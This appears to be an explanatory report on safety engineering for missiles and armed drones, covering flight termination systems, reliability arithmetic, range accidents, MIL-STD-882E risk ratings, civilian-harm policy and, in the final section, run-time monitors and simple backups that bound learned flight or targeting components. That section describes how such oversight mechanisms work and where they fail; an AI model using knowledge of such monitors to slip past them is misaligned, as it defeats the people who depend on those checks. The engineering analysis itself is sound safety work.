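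An autonomous flight termination system makes the decision on board. It compares the vehicle's position and motion with limits loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. A Falcon 9 rocket made the first launch with one in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. The council lets such a system replace the officer's command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. It also requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gap longer than three seconds.

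A correct decision to destroy a vehicle may not stop it in time. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the onboard system of SpaceX's Starship rocket issued a destruct command and fired all its detonators as expected, but the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay". With the predicted impact point moving at several kilometers per second, such a delay can use up the whole safety margin.

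### What a reliability of 0.999 means

Ranges judge a test by its risk to people, under the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), or RCC 321. The usual measure is expected casualties, the average number of people a flight would kill or seriously injure. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules for commercial launches limit total expected casualties among the public to 100 per million launches, and the risk to any one person to one in a million per launch. Military ranges have long used the same two figures. Sandia National Laboratories has also long used the one-in-a-million limit, which Keese and Barton's *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* describes as the maximum for bystanders at hazardous tests.

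Invented numbers can illustrate what a termination system contributes. Suppose one missile in 100 goes astray and, if not stopped, would injure or kill everyone in an area of 1,000 square meters where it lands. The termination system drops the stray missile on empty ground 999 times in 1,000.

| Where a stray would land | People per km² | Expected casualties per million flights, no termination | With termination |
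|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Farmland | 50 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Town | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50 |

The missile meets the limit of 100 over desert without a termination system, but near a town it needs one that almost never fails. RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, so the evidence must rule out a lower reliability at that confidence level.

Proving this by trials alone would take a great many of them. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To rule out a system that bad with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

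n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The program needs 2,995 trials without a failure, and no program will destroy that many missiles to check a safety device. One failure raises the number to about 4,740. Even a much better system, one that fails only once in 10,000 trials, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

Two independent chains make the figure easier to reach. If each chain fails 3.16% of the time, both fail together 0.1% of the time, and 94 trials of a chain without a failure would be enough. But, as with the voting channels, if a shared cause were behind just 5% of each chain's failures, it alone would disable both chains about 0.16% of the time, which is already more than 0.1%.

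The council therefore treats a system as meeting the 0.999 figure if it complies with the rest of the standard, which covers the design, the testing of components and a check of the whole system before flight. For example, electronic parts go through repeated cycles of heat and cold beyond what is expected in flight. This is a reasonable way to find weak parts, but it makes 0.999 a prediction from good practice rather than a measured rate. The figure also covers only the chance that the system works when needed, not the chance of an accidental termination. An accidental termination that endangers nobody counts as a risk to the mission, and the program may formally accept that risk.

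### A stray signal and a headset wire

The US Air Force lost a $45 million Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone then in development, to an accidental termination on 29 March 1999. The drone crashed about 20 minutes into its flight. An Air Force release from the next day, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999), reports no injuries or property damage on the ground.

NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) describes the Global Hawk as healthy when it received the commands to arm and destruct from a range that wasn't involved in its flight. The Air Force traced the commands to a test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to AP (1999), the Air Force's accident board found that the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the signal from its own base and began to receive the next strongest. At 41,000 feet (about 12,500 meters), an aircraft can receive a ground signal from about 460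 kilometers away over flat land. Norris puts the source of the commands more than 250 kilometers away. At that distance, the curve of the Earth would have blocked the signal for an aircraft below about 3,700 meters.

The termination system worked as designed. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its flaps for a spiral and dived into the desert. Requiring an arming command first didn't prevent this, because the team at Nellis was sending a complete and valid sequence. FlightGlobal reports that ranges had to coordinate their frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate ones. A board spokesman blamed nobody and said the signal system was no longer in use.

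In November 2001 an accidental destruct command ended the flight of the Army's Strategic Target System missile about 55 seconds after launch, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001). This loss and another helped start a program to encrypt termination signals. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, a paper on the system's flight demonstration, notes that the most common systems at the time were not encrypted. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 covers the enhanced receivers but keeps requirements for the older analog type.

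The Navy came close to a similar accident in 2011 with a Fire Scout, the uncrewed helicopter that had strayed into Washington's airspace the year before. This time the command came from the aircraft's own control station. CDR Salamander's *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report* (2011) quotes a June 2011 report by the Pentagon's test office, which found that the space bar on the operator's keyboard acted as an "Enter" key for whichever window was selected. Aboard the frigate USS Halyburton, an operator's headset cord hit the space bar and started the self-destruct countdown. The software could also cut the link to the aircraft when an operator deleted a target from a list.

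The test office, DOT&E, confirms the June report and the Halyburton's deployment in its 2011 review of the program, but doesn't mention the headset. According to Fox News' *Single keystroke nearly self destructs unmanned Navy copter*, self-destruction took several steps, and the helicopter survived. A countdown gives an operator time to notice a mistake, but on a test range the same delay might let a stray missile reach a town. The Halyburton's deployment included counter-piracy patrols and operations off Libya, so this is one of the few public cases showing what a destruct function does outside a test range.

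### The drone that didn't turn away

The opposite failure occurred off California on 16 November 2013. A target control team at Point Mugu launched a BQM-74 drone directly at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville to give the crew practice against an incoming missile, then ordered it to turn away. The control system did not carry out the order. The drone tore a 3-foot hole in the hull and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. Repairs cost about $30 million. It was the most serious accident of its kind since 1983, when a target drone hit the frigate Antrim and killed a civilian, according to Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015).

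In its investigation report of 28 March 2014, published by USNI News (2014), the Navy blamed both equipment and people. Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019) quotes the report's finding that a wrong configuration had flooded the control network with messages and made it unstable. The team on shore knew the system had failed or misbehaved several times that day, but launched anyway and didn't tell the ship about the problems.

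Range staff called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds after the impact. To stop the drone 4 kilometers short of the ship at its top speed of 515 knots, someone would have had to act 15 seconds before impact, 32 seconds earlier than the call. A termination system with a reliability of 0.999 can't make up for that delay, because the figure covers only whether the system works once someone sends the command.

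As a last defense, the crew could have shot at the drone, as the ship's weapon system recommended, but they didn't. In earlier exercises, the radar display had kept showing drones as inbound after they had turned away, so a real threat looked much like an ordinary test. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that almost everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence in the system" slowed their response. He criticized the captain for not using every available tool to protect the ship.

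The signal loss that triggers a fail-safe may not occur in such a case either. A link can carry heavy traffic and still fail to deliver the critical order. The council warns designers to look for faults that keep a vehicle from detecting that it has stopped receiving valid commands.

### Aircraft flown by AI

The council requires uncrewed aircraft that can fly themselves to have a termination system separate from their ordinary command link. The termination system has priority, and the command link must not be able to override it or cause it to fail. This separation matters more than usual when a learned component flies the aircraft, because nobody can list in advance every way the component might go wrong, but the termination receiver can end the flight without identifying the error.

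The other approach is to keep a pilot on board. In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot in the cockpit. A pilot who takes over can usually bring the aircraft home, whereas a termination system can only control where it crashes. Drones built without a cockpit don't have this option. One of them, a YFQ-42A, crashed in California in April 2026 because of an autopilot error, and termination could at most have kept the wreck on cleared ground. RCC 319 applies only where the range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system, so it doesn't establish whether any particular aircraft carried one.

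### The same device in combat

In the table above, termination cut the expected casualties near a town from 50,000 to 50 per million flights because the wreckage landed somewhere else. If a stray missile in wartime is already over a town, destroying it drops the wreckage on that town, and the reliability of the device hardly matters. This may still be better than letting a live warhead land, but it is not a safe state.

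Ending the flight can also kill the people the weapon was protecting. Let s be the chance that a weapon strays and Ls the deaths that a stray would cause. Let q be the chance that the device ends a good flight by mistake, and Lm the deaths if the mission fails. Even if every stray can fall on empty ground, the device saves lives only when

q × Lm < s × Ls

Suppose one interceptor in 100 strays and would then kill five people, and that eight soldiers die if an interceptor doesn't arrive. A termination device saves more lives than it loses only if it ends fewer than about one good flight in 160 by mistake. On a test range, nobody dies if the interceptor doesn't arrive, so an accidental termination wastes only money and time.

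An enemy will try to set off the termination device. If the signal isn't encrypted, the enemy can imitate it, and the Global Hawk responded to a command sent from 250 kilometers away that wasn't meant for it. Encryption largely solves this unless the enemy captures a weapon with usable keys inside. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, so the designer has to choose what the weapon does when it loses the signal. If it destroys itself, the enemy can bring it down by jamming, and if it continues, jamming can keep its own side from stopping it.

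NASA (2023) warns that termination units developed for uncrewed rockets are now going onto crewed ones. These units protect the public and the ground crew but do not adequately protect the people on board, because they lack controls against accidental activation and protection for an emergency escape. Soldiers relying on an interceptor are in much the same position as that crew, because a device that ends the flight can endanger anyone who depends on the vehicle.

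An onboard system is the most promising part of the test equipment to keep in combat, since it needs no signal from the weapon's owner. It could check whether the weapon has left its approved area, then lock the warhead and steer for a chosen crash point instead of breaking up over whatever is below. But an enemy who jams satellite navigation could easily cause gaps in its tracking data longer than the three seconds that RCC 319 allows, and a weapon that aborted whenever this happened would seldom reach its target.

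Removing the termination device also makes the test record a weaker guide to safety in combat. If a program ends 3 of 200 test flights and nobody is hurt, the lack of injuries is evidence about the range and its termination system. The weapon's own reliability has to be judged from the three flights that strayed. Without the device, 1.5% of combat launches might continue off course as those three would have.

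## What does MIL-STD-882 ask for, and what does it leave out?

A weapon fielded without the termination device used in testing has some chance of killing the wrong people, and somebody has to decide whether that chance is low enough. US programs make this decision using MIL-STD-882, the military's standard for system safety. Its first edition dates from July 1969, according to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012, and the Pentagon amended it in September 2023.

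A program can use the standard to trace and reduce the harm a weapon might do by accident. The standard is much less useful for preventing deaths caused by a weapon not firing.

### Eight steps

The standard binds a company when a contract calls for it. If the contract names no specific tasks, only the definitions and the general requirements apply. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that the definitions are mandatory so that the whole department and its contractors use the same terms. The general requirements set out eight steps, which might look like this for an armed drone that loses its link:

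| Step | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Document the approach | Records how it will manage hazards and who may accept risks | Names the officials who will sign |
| 2. Identify hazards | Lists them in a tracking system that the government can also see | "Stored route home is out of date" |
| 3. Assess risk | Rates the severity and probability of each possible mishap | Could kill, unlikely but possible |
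| 4. Identify remedies | Estimates how much each would reduce the risk | Automatic route check, second recovery point |
| 5. Reduce risk | Chooses remedies and builds them | Builds the route check |
| 6. Verify | Tests or analyzes whether the remedies work | Interrupts the link repeatedly in flight tests |
| 7. Accept the remaining risk | Gets a signature before exposing anyone to it | An official signs for what is left |
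| 8. Manage the risk in service | Watches mishap reports and changes in use | Reopens the entry when the drone moves to a new base |

In the third step, the program assigns each possible mishap one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause death or permanent total disability, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make somebody miss at least a day of work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible.

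The program then estimates how likely the mishap is over the life of one item, such as a single drone. The Department of Defense prefers real failure data but allows descriptions in words, such as "unlikely, but possible". The numbers below are the example values from the standard's appendix.

| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
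| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot reduce a hazard to that level.

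Each cell in this table covers a very wide range of risks. A one-in-1,100 chance of shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board is Catastrophic and Remote, and so is a one-in-900,000 chance of killing a single mechanic. Both count as Serious, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 200,000. The break-even rule for firing on an unknown aircraft depended heavily on whether the aircraft might be an airliner or a two-seat jet, and the table can't represent that difference. This matters less when the table is used only for its main job, which is to sort hazards and determine who signs for them, but it would be a mistake to use it to choose between two default behaviors.

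### Which remedy, and whose signature

Programs have to consider remedies in a fixed order, from most to least effective. The first is to design the hazard out, for example by not arming a drone that only needs to take pictures. The second is a design change that makes the mishap rarer or less severe, such as a smaller warhead. The third is an engineered feature, such as a lock that blocks the weapons when the link drops. Warning devices come fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. Programs should avoid relying on that last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards.

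The Reaper crash at Kanoya shows why the standard's order of remedies makes sense. Only warnings and a crew procedure, the two weakest kinds of remedy, guarded against the idle throttle. An automatic throttle check would have been an engineered feature, which the standard ranks higher.

The order doesn't tell a designer how strong a remedy has to be for a given risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for providing little definition of "risk-rated mitigation strategies", and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard. The 2012 text also has no entry for "safe state" among its 49 definitions. A program can follow all eight steps without ever writing down what state the weapon should fall back to.

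An official has to accept any risk that remains after the available remedies. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a program executive officer (who oversees a group of programs) accepts Serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts High ones. A user representative at the same level as the accepting official must formally agree to every Serious or High risk.

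Local rules can differ from the standard. A U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 lets the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center in Tennessee, approve High risks there without first consulting anyone outside the complex. Higher safety offices hear about the decision within five working days. The supplement also relabels the standard's Serious risks as Medium.

### Rating the lost-link logic

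The probability column doesn't work for software. A bolt has a failure rate because factories have made millions of similar bolts, but most software serves one application and has no such history. The Department of Defense therefore has programs rate a software function by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. There are five control categories:

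1. **Autonomous** software controls the hardware, and nobody and nothing can reliably step in to prevent the mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous** software controls the hardware too, but an independent safeguard has time to step in, or an operator has time to act on a warning.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant** software gives commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards behind them.
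4. **Influential** software gives operators safety information, but they don't need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. Software with **no safety impact** does none of this.

Combining the category with the severity gives the software criticality index. A lower number means that the program has to do more work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
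| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The standard calls that work the level of rigor. Index 5 requires none of it. Index 4 requires only tests aimed at safety. Index 3 requires those tests to be in-depth and adds an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

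When an armed drone loses its link, its control logic decides what it does next. A wrong choice could lead the drone to fire a missile at the wrong people, fly into an airliner's path or come down with a live munition beside a ground crew. Each of these could kill, so the severity is Catastrophic.

The control category is harder to choose. Suppose that in normal operation the drone's software only proposes actions, an operator approves each one, and several independent safeguards back up the operator. An engineer who rates all the drone's decision software together would put it in category 3, which gives an index of 2. But the lost-link logic runs only when there is no link, so no operator can approve its actions. Unless something else on the drone can intervene, that logic belongs in category 1, which gives an index of 1.

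The rating therefore depends on whether anyone can still intervene, and this function starts when the operator loses the link. Category 2 requires time for "predetermined safe detection and intervention". Even if most links come back within seconds, relying on the operator to step in afterward doesn't meet that requirement, because nobody can plan on a link that may not return.

Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds only the code analysis, but for this function that may be the most useful task of all. Somebody reading the code might ask what happens if a command arrives just as the routine is about to start, which is how a Fire Scout came to abandon its lost-link routine in 2010. (Reading code helps much less with a learned component.)

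If the operator could only override the software, instead of having to approve each action, the function would have started in category 2. Its index would already have been 1, which requires the most rigor, because all category 2 software that could kill somebody gets that index. Losing the link would then change the category without adding any work. If the worst the function could cause were a permanent partial disability, losing the link would change the index from 2 to 1 and require more work.

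The safeguard can also be automatic. A program could add a separate lock that blocks the weapons unless it keeps receiving a signal from the operator. An error in the lost-link logic could then no longer fire a missile, which is a good reason to put weapons release in category 2. The lock wouldn't stop the drone from flying into an airliner, so the route-planning logic would stay in category 1.

A program can easily miss this. Programs have to assess risks across all of a system's modes, but the standard's examples are maintenance, test, operation, storage, transport and demilitarization. A program that copies this list will rate the drone in "operation", where there is normally an operator. Listing "operation with no link" as a separate mode would avoid the mistake.

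A program can also leave the tasks for index 1 incomplete, but it has to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the tasks or prepares a formal request for somebody to accept a High risk. So under the standard, the military can field a drone whose lost-link code nobody has analyzed, but only with a senior official's signature and the users' agreement.

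### Deaths that don't count as mishaps

A mishap is unintentional harm, so a drone strike that hits a civilian by mistake counts, as does a Patriot battery's killing of a Navy pilot in April 2003. The Reaper accident at Kanoya was a Catastrophic mishap on cost alone, because the aircraft was worth $21.5 million.

Under MIL-STD-882, the deaths of soldiers killed because a drone held its fire usually don't count as mishaps, since the enemy killed them on purpose. Programs generally treat such deaths as a performance problem, meaning that the weapon stopped fewer attackers than required. Testers measure performance against the requirements, while a separate safety team keeps the list of hazards.

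This split can affect which default a program chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones guarding a small outpost lose their links 1,000 times in all, ten times in each drone's life. In 10 of these cases an attack arrives before the link returns, and each attack that gets through kills four soldiers. Drones that keep defending stop half of these attacks, but they also fire at the wrong target twice, killing three civilians each time.

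| Default after losing the link | Lock the weapons | Keep defending |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by the drones | 0 | 6 |
| Soldiers killed by the enemy | 40 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 40 | 26 |
| Rating for firing at the wrong target | Medium | High |
| Who has to sign | Program manager | Top acquisition official, with the users' agreement |

Two wrong shots in 1,000 lost links give a 2% chance of a wrong shot over a drone's life, which makes the risk Probable and therefore High. With the weapons locked, the program might put that chance below one in a million, which makes the risk Medium. Locking the weapons is therefore easier to get approved, even though it leads to more deaths. It also doesn't need the users' formal agreement, although they are the people it leaves undefended.

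If the program also rated the danger that an attack gets through, both defaults would be rated High. The total risk over a drone's life would be 10% with the weapons locked and 5% if the drones kept defending. The table still wouldn't show which default was better, and the lower total wouldn't make it lawful to fire at something nobody had verified. But the same senior official would see the risk of both sets of deaths before choosing.

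There are good arguments for the split. If every death that a better weapon could have prevented were a mishap, a missile's limited range would be a hazard, and so would an army's decision to buy fewer missiles. The list of hazards would grow until it was useless, and its ratings would change whenever the enemy bought something new. A safety team also has to be able to insist on a lock when everyone else in the program wants the weapon to fire sooner. If engineers could remove a lock by estimating how many soldiers might die because of it, few locks would remain, because such estimates are easy to inflate. Performance already has powerful advocates in the program manager and the users.

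Defenders of the standard can also reply that the performance test would expose the problem, but it would do so only if the testers cut the link during an attack. A drone that leaves an outpost undefended 10 times in 1,000 lost links should then do badly. If one team tests defense with a working link and another tests lost links on an empty range, both can report success without detecting the failure that leads to the 40 deaths.

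Some of the text suggests that a program can count harm from a weapon's failure to act as well as harm from its actions. The Department of Defense defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in" a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. Not working can therefore be a safety failure. An ejection seat, for example, kills the pilot if it fails when needed. A weapon guarding an outpost is similar, because it also protects people from a danger it did not create.

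The difficulty is the word "directly". A pilot whose seat fails dies in the crash with no one else's decision in between, whereas an undefended soldier dies because an enemy chose to attack. The foreword also describes the aim as protecting people from "accidental" death, which an enemy attack is not. The definition of system safety lists operational effectiveness, time and cost as constraints within which engineers reduce risk, so effectiveness isn't part of the risk itself.

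On balance, the text permits a program to count both but gives it no reason to. A willing program manager could list "weapons locked while people depend on them" as a hazard, rate it and have the users sign, but a manager who leaves it off the list breaks no rule. Programs can also use their own severity and probability tables if their service formally approves. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapts the standard to the center's own work.

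### Why fuzes are easier

A fuze is the device that sets off a munition's main charge. Unlike the armed drone, it has a state that is safe nearly everywhere. It stays unarmed until it detects two independent signs of a real launch. For an artillery shell, these are typically the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin. A shell dropped off a truck undergoes neither in the right form, so it should stay harmless.

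When a fuze has a clear safe state, engineers can set numerical limits on how often it may leave that state too early. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the fuze standard, allows one failure in a million fuzes before the arming sequence starts. Slides from NDIA in 2024 give the same figure, then looser limits on early arming of one in 10,000 before the shell leaves the tube and one in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away. They also describe the main purpose of the analysis as proving that no single failure can make the fuze unsafe. MIL-STD-882's Improbable level begins at one in a million, so a fuze that does better than its limit carries a Medium risk.

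These limits stop applying at safe separation, or at the point where "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) shows this on a timeline, with fuze safety first and fuze reliability afterwards. Fuze engineers therefore also separate safety from performance, but the two apply at different times. A shell has to be harmless beside the gun crew and deadly a few kilometers away, whereas a drone guarding an outpost after losing its link has to be both at the same time and place.

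A program that wants a fuze also has less room to judge for itself whether the fuze is safe enough. The U.S. Army's *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* describes an independent board of experts that decides whether each new design meets all the safety requirements. The Navy and the Air Force have similar bodies.

Armed drones also make fuzes harder to design. Unlike a shell, a drone may return with its munition, so the fuze has to become safe again after it has been armed. Ostar-Exel and Picinic report new guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes that are meant to be "safe and recoverable", and a matching NATO standard due for ratification in September 2026. The main US fuze standard dates from 2017, and a revision has begun. A July 2025 memo from the defense secretary gives weapons boards 30 days to answer requests to arm small drones. That is reasonable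 for a familiar fuze on a new drone, but short for working out where a new weapon is safe.

### Change 1 and civilian harm

Change 1, the 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E, came out of the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022. Action 4.k of the plan called for updating the standard so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that help to protect civilians. Its examples were the ability to render a weapon safe, a pre-planned abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. The crash point that planners choose for a Storm Shadow missile is a feature of this kind.

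The amendment that followed includes none of the three features named in the action plan. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes each change. The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments and adds civilian-harm planners to the people who should use the standard. The standard also has a new definition of civilian harm. The first of the eight steps now lists civilian-harm requirements as an example of requirements that a program should identify and pass on to its suppliers. The other changes are minor.

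The new definition of civilian harm is broader than that of a mishap. It covers civilian deaths and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations, whether or not anybody intended them, and as far as practicable it extends to the services that civilian life depends on. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted count as civilian harm, even if an analyst decides they weren't a mishap. But neither Hales nor DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, report any change to the definition of a mishap or to the risk table. A program therefore doesn't have to rate foreseen civilian deaths, and has to deal with them only if somebody has written a civilian-harm requirement for that weapon.

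Few of the people who might write such requirements are left. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of September 2025. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025.) In February 2025, officials proposed cutting or ending the program. No decision followed, but offices stopped work, staff left, and the steering committee didn't meet again after December 2024. The inspector general had rated the objective that includes action 4.k "mostly complete" in early 2025, partly because of the update to MIL-STD-882E, and later changed the rating to "at risk".

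The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a new plan to comply with the law, and said that a review of its civilian-harm policy would finish by the end of 2026. Until then, a contractor who reads Change 1 and asks for the civilian-harm requirements may find nobody to provide them.

### Waiting for the next edition

The department had begun to reconsider the whole standard before it wrote Change 1. Federal policy favors standards from private bodies over the government's own where they are practical, so in 2021 the department set up a working group to see whether one could replace MIL-STD-882E. The group identified 31 candidates and, according to Hales, found only one worth a full evaluation, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010. It rejected that standard in December 2022. GEIA-STD-0010 had no mandatory risk table, didn't require approval before exposing people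 to a hazard, and wasn't written in language that a contract could enforce.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that engineers from the military services had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. A working group had scheduled six meetings to review the gaps and could still recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or replacing part of it. If the Defense Department kept it, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages, and then begin planning an 882G.

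In May 2026 both the inspector general and the Air Force were still citing 882E with Change 1, and no 882F appears to be public as of early December. DeLuca and Vega gave the number of gaps but did not list them, so it is unclear whether the split between safety and performance is one of them. One more sentence in the definition of a safety-critical function might be enough to settle whether a weapon's failure to protect people counts as a safety failure or only a performance failure.

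## How can a learned component be given a fallback?

Engineers can find a mistake in a lost-link routine by reading its code, but reading the code of a learned component reveals much less. The component's behavior comes from numbers set during training, often millions of them, and nobody can identify the ones that make it label a vehicle as an ambulance. A weapons program can instead add simple software that monitors the weapon's behavior and takes over before the weapon crosses a limit. This works well for keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, but badly for checking what the aircraft's software has recognized.

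### Wrong without being broken

Engineers usually begin failure analysis by asking what happens if a part breaks, such as a wire snapping or a computer stopping, and then design a response. Most fallbacks need an event like this to start them. A railway signal turns red because current stops flowing, and a lost-link profile starts because a signal is missing. If a recognition program labels an ambulance as an army truck, there is no such event. Every part works, and the wrong answer arrives on time in the same form as a correct one.

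In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense recommends that a weapon stop selecting targets by itself when it detects a fault in its target classification, and alert the operator. This helps if the camera fails or the program crashes, but not if the model mistakes an ambulance for a target, because the weapon hasn't detected a fault. The guide also suggests setting confidence boundaries for a model, rejecting any answer outside them and giving that decision to a person. This should catch some errors, but a model can be wrong with high confidence, and a jammed drone can't pass the decision to a person.

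Testing doesn't close the gap either. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) explains that engineers check ordinary software by reviewing its code and testing every condition that affects a decision. These methods don't work on a trained model. Testing every possible input is feasible in theory for some designs, but it takes far too long. A black-and-white image of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion tests per second. Engineers often have no specification to test against either, since nobody can write down exactly what an ambulance looks like from every angle in every kind of weather.

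### A monitor, a switch and a simple backup

Run-time assurance checks a system's behavior while it operates, instead of relying only on proof beforehand. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard that its publisher numbers F3269, divides the job among five parts:

1. The **complex function** does the main work. It can be a learned component, and nobody has to prove that it is correct.
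2. The **input manager** checks incoming data, for example by comparing a reported position with the aircraft's speed and heading.
3. The **safety monitor** compares the aircraft's behavior with limits that designers set in advance.
4. The **switch** passes on commands from either the complex function or the backup, as the monitor directs.
5. The **recovery function** is the backup, which keeps the aircraft within its limits.

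The last four need evidence that they work. They are much simpler than the complex function, so that evidence is easier to get.

Suppose a learned program flies a quadcopter at 30 meters per second towards the edge of its approved area. The quadcopter can brake at 10 meters per second squared, and its recovery function is to brake to a hover. From speed v, with braking a, stopping takes a distance of

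v² / 2a

which is 45 meters here. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the quadcopter covers 3 meters. When the edge is 50 meters away, the monitor works out that the next command would leave the quadcopter 47 meters from the edge. Since it could still stop, the command goes through. The command after that would leave it 44 meters away, which is too close, so the switch rejects the command and the quadcopter brakes from 47 meters. In practice the designer adds a margin for errors in position and delays in braking, so the switch comes earlier.

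The monitor checks only whether the backup would still work after the next command, not why the program chose to fly towards the edge. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, shows that if the backup works at the start and the model of the vehicle is accurate, this check keeps the vehicle within its limits whatever the main program does. Engineers can replace the program without proving this again. Even the backup plan can come from unverified software, as long as the monitor checks each plan. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

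The backup has to end in a state the vehicle can maintain. For a quadcopter, that can be a hover. An airplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly safely. For an armed drone, either state is safe only temporarily, because the drone will run out of power or fuel.

The designer also has to decide when the main program gets control back. If that happens as soon as the danger has passed, the program may head straight into it again, and the aircraft will jerk between two sets of commands. The backup can instead keep control until a separate condition is met, such as approval from a person. That is safer after an unexplained error, but a drone without a link can't get a person's approval.

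### From sorting numbers to flying aircraft

The idea predates today's learned components. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and others developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. Early work on it includes Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, published by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

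*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list but can only rearrange items, not change them. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead.

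This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. Checking a steering command is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. Sha proposes checking its consequences instead. If the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command, the command gets "the benefit of doubt". Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has an advanced flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the older 747's. The advanced controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

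ASTM, an international standards organization, first published F3269 for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. In its 2021 guide, the Pentagon cites the 2017 version as an example of a "deterministic checkpoint", a point in a process where an operator or simple, predictable software can review the complex software's planned actions and step in.

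The term "checkpoint" covers both a person who approves each shot and a program that checks altitude. The guide recommends limiting how long an autonomous function can run, where it can run and how far it can control the vehicle's movements. Where no person can supervise, checkpoints should enforce those limits. A drone without a link can use only automatic checkpoints.

### The jet that pulls itself up

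The best evidence that the method works in service comes from fighter jets with human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

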